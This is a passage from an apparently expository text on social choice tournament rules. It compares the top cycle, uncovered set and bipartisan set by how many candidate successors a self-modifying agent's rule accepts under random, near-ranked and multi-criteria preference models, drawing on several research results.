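Suppose we add one member of Y to X. If it comes from Y₂, it loses to X₁ and beats X₂, just like *a* on the original menu. If it comes from Y₁, it beats X₁ and loses to X₂, just like *a* after the reversal. The rule rejects *a* in both cases, so it rejects the added member. By α̂, it must then choose the same successors from X with that member as from X alone. This is true for every member of Y, so by γ̂ the rule must also choose those same successors, all of them in X, when X and Y are combined.

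The copies play symmetrical roles, so the same argument shows that everything the rule chooses from the combined menu comes from Y. But X and Y have no members in common and the rule has to choose something, so it can't have rejected *a* both times.

For any successor *a*, we can divide all tournaments of a given size into pairs that differ only by reversing *a*'s comparisons. A stable rule accepts *a* in at least one tournament of each pair, so it accepts *a* in at least half of all tournaments. This holds for every successor, so on average across these tournaments the rule accepts at least half of the menu.

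The bipartisan set accepts *a* exactly once in each pair. It accepts *a* if the equilibrium lottery for the menu without *a* is more likely to produce something that *a* beats than something that beats *a*, and rejects *a* if the opposite is true. Reversing *a*'s comparisons swaps these two probabilities, which can't be equal because the weights in the lottery are whole numbers with an odd total.

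In Menu 1, for example, the lottery without A− gives A, B and C a probability of 1/3 each. A− beats only B, so the bipartisan set excludes it. If we reverse A−'s comparisons, it beats A and C, and the bipartisan set includes it. The top cycle includes A− in both cases, which is why it includes more than half of the successors on average.

Brandt and colleagues prove that no other stable rule matches the bipartisan set's average if it must also be composition-consistent, monotonic and *regular*. A regular rule accepts every successor on a menu where each has as many wins as losses. A stable rule that lacks one of these three properties might conceivably match the average. They regard the result as a strong argument for the bipartisan set if consistency matters. They also say that regularity is less appealing than the other conditions, although a rule that relied on counting wins would satisfy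 it automatically.

A stable rule can still accept a small share of a particular menu. The bipartisan set is stable and accepts only three of the 300 successors in the ranked families. A low average also depends on how many hopeless successors the menu contains. If the agent deletes the 297 rejected successors, stability requires the rule to accept the same three again, so its share of the menu accepted rises from 1 percent to 100 percent.

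An agent that thinks half the successors is too many to accept could use Copeland's rule, which accepts at most half on average but isn't stable. Fey advises against reading much into the shorter list. On a long random menu, the successor with the most wins usually has only slightly more than the runner-up, relative to the size of the menu. With hundreds of successors, the agent would be rejecting nearly all of them because of a few comparisons that could easily have gone the other way.

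### Menus that are almost ranked

Most agents will find some successors better than others overall, so fair coin tosses overstate the disorder in their preferences. A less extreme model starts with a ranking and reverses each comparison independently with some probability *p*. This model could produce the example at the start of this section, a ranking with one reversed pair.

In *Robust bounds on choosing from large tournaments*, Saile and Suksompong (2019) study how small *p* must be before the rules start to reject successors. For the top cycle, the threshold is around 1/*n*. On a long menu, the top cycle almost certainly contains every successor if *p* is much larger than that, and only one if *p* is much smaller.

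At the dividing line, both results are common. Suppose there are 100 successors and *p* is 1 percent, so that the agent reverses about 50 of its 4,950 comparisons. The first successor in the ranking beats all the others with probability of about 0.37, and the last loses to all the others with about the same probability. If neither happens, which has a probability of about 0.4, the top cycle contains all 100. This ignores the small chance that some other successor beats all the others or that the menu splits somewhere in the middle. The top cycle may therefore rule out no successors even for an agent whose preferences follow a ranking 99 percent of the time.

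The uncovered set still rejects some successors when reversals are much more common. It starts accepting all of them when *p* is around √(log *n*/*n*), where log is the natural logarithm. Saile and Suksompong prove that on long menus it almost certainly accepts every successor if *p* is more than √2 times that value, and almost certainly rejects at least one if *p* is less than 0.6 times it. For 1,000 successors, these limits are about 12 percent and 5 percent. The proofs apply as *n* grows without limit, but simulations on menus of up to 1,000 successors, with 10,000 menus at each setting, agreed with them.

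A rule that rejects something may reject just one successor out of a thousand, so Manurangsi and Suksompong ask when the uncovered set rejects most of the menu. They find that this happens only when *p* is below the order of log *n*/*n*, about 0.7 percent for 1,000 successors. Between that level and the higher one, the uncovered set typically rejects some successors but keeps most.

The uncovered set is much more selective than the top cycle here, almost entirely because it requires a successor to reach every other in at most two wins. If we allow three, the level of *p* at which every successor on a long menu qualifies falls from the order of √(log *n*/*n*) to the order of log *n*/*n*. If we allow six, it falls to about 1/*n*, the same as for the top cycle, which allows any number.

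The chance of reversal need not be the same for every comparison. A first-rate successor should lose to a terrible one less often than to a close rival, and some weak successors may do unusually well against particular strong ones. Saile and Suksompong allow for this by giving each pair its own probability, anywhere between *p* and 1 − *p*, without assuming any ranking. The top cycle and the uncovered set still include every successor on long menus when *p* is above the levels already given.

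They also simulated a model in which the stronger successor's chance of winning depends on how far apart the two are in the ranking. Even in the most orderly version, where the first successor always beats the last, both rules stopped rejecting anything as menus grew, because most successors on a long menu have many close rivals. With 100 successors, the first beats the tenth only about 55 percent of the time.

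All these models assume that the comparisons are independent, which is the assumption a self-modifying agent is most likely to violate. If A beats B by a comfortable margin, a slightly worse copy of A will beat B too. On the menu with three ranked families, 30,000 of the 44,850 comparisons follow from three facts: A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. If the agent had tossed a coin for each of those 30,000 comparisons, the uncovered set would almost certainly have contained all 300 successors instead of three.

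### Preferences that come from several criteria

Comparisons also stop being independent when the agent decides them by a majority of criteria. Suppose three criteria each rank three successors, and every combination of rankings is equally likely. If we label the successors A, B and C in the first criterion's order, the majority preferences form a cycle only when one of the other criteria ranks them B, C, A and the other ranks them C, A, B. Two of the 36 possible pairs of rankings for those criteria do this, so the chance of a cycle is 1/18, compared with 1/4 for coin tosses.

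Using criteria isn't enough to keep the choice set small, though. Fey describes a 1981 result by Colin Bell, who gave each of a large number of voters a random ranking and then took the majority preferences. On long menus, the top cycle still almost always contained every option. An agent with many unrelated criteria would be in the same position.

The choice sets get smaller when the criteria share a structure. Fey mentions simulations by De Donder in which each voter has an ideal policy and prefers policies closer to it. In these simulations, the uncovered set and the bipartisan set both narrowed the options sharply. An agent's criteria could work like this if, for example, each had a different ideal balance between caution and speed and ranked successors by how close they came to it.

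In the broadest test, which Saile and Suksompong summarise, Hans Georg Seedig and Felix Brandt applied eleven tournament rules to real preference data and to artificial voters generated in three ways. In the first, every ranking was equally likely for each voter. In the second, called a Mallows mixture, the voters' rankings were scattered around a few central ones. In the third, the Pólya–Eggenberger urn model, each ranking drawn became more likely for later voters, so the group drifted towards agreement. Most of the rules rejected far more candidates under these more realistic conditions than the theorems about coin tosses would suggest.

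Real preferences are even more orderly. *Majority Relations and Tournament Solutions* (Seedig, 2014) reports that the top cycle very rarely has more than three members in real-world data. All the other rules discussed here choose from within the top cycle, so when it has at most three members, they leave at most three successors. The agent's choice of rule would then hardly matter, because every rule accepts all three members of a three-member top cycle.

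Seedig also looked for groups of near-copies, and found them rarely in menus generated by coin tosses but very often in menus from the more realistic models. This favours composition-consistent rules, which can reject most of a group when the preferences within it are orderly. It also suggests that the menu of three families, though artificial, may be closer than a random menu to what an agent would face, particularly if the agent makes its candidates by adjusting a few basic designs.

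But data about voters may not carry over to an agent's criteria. Voters' rankings often resemble each other because voters agree about which candidates are hopeless. An agent's criteria may conflict much more, since changes that improve memory could make a successor slower or less even-tempered. With two criteria, once the agent removes every successor that is worse than another on both, the criteria rank the remaining successors in exactly opposite orders.
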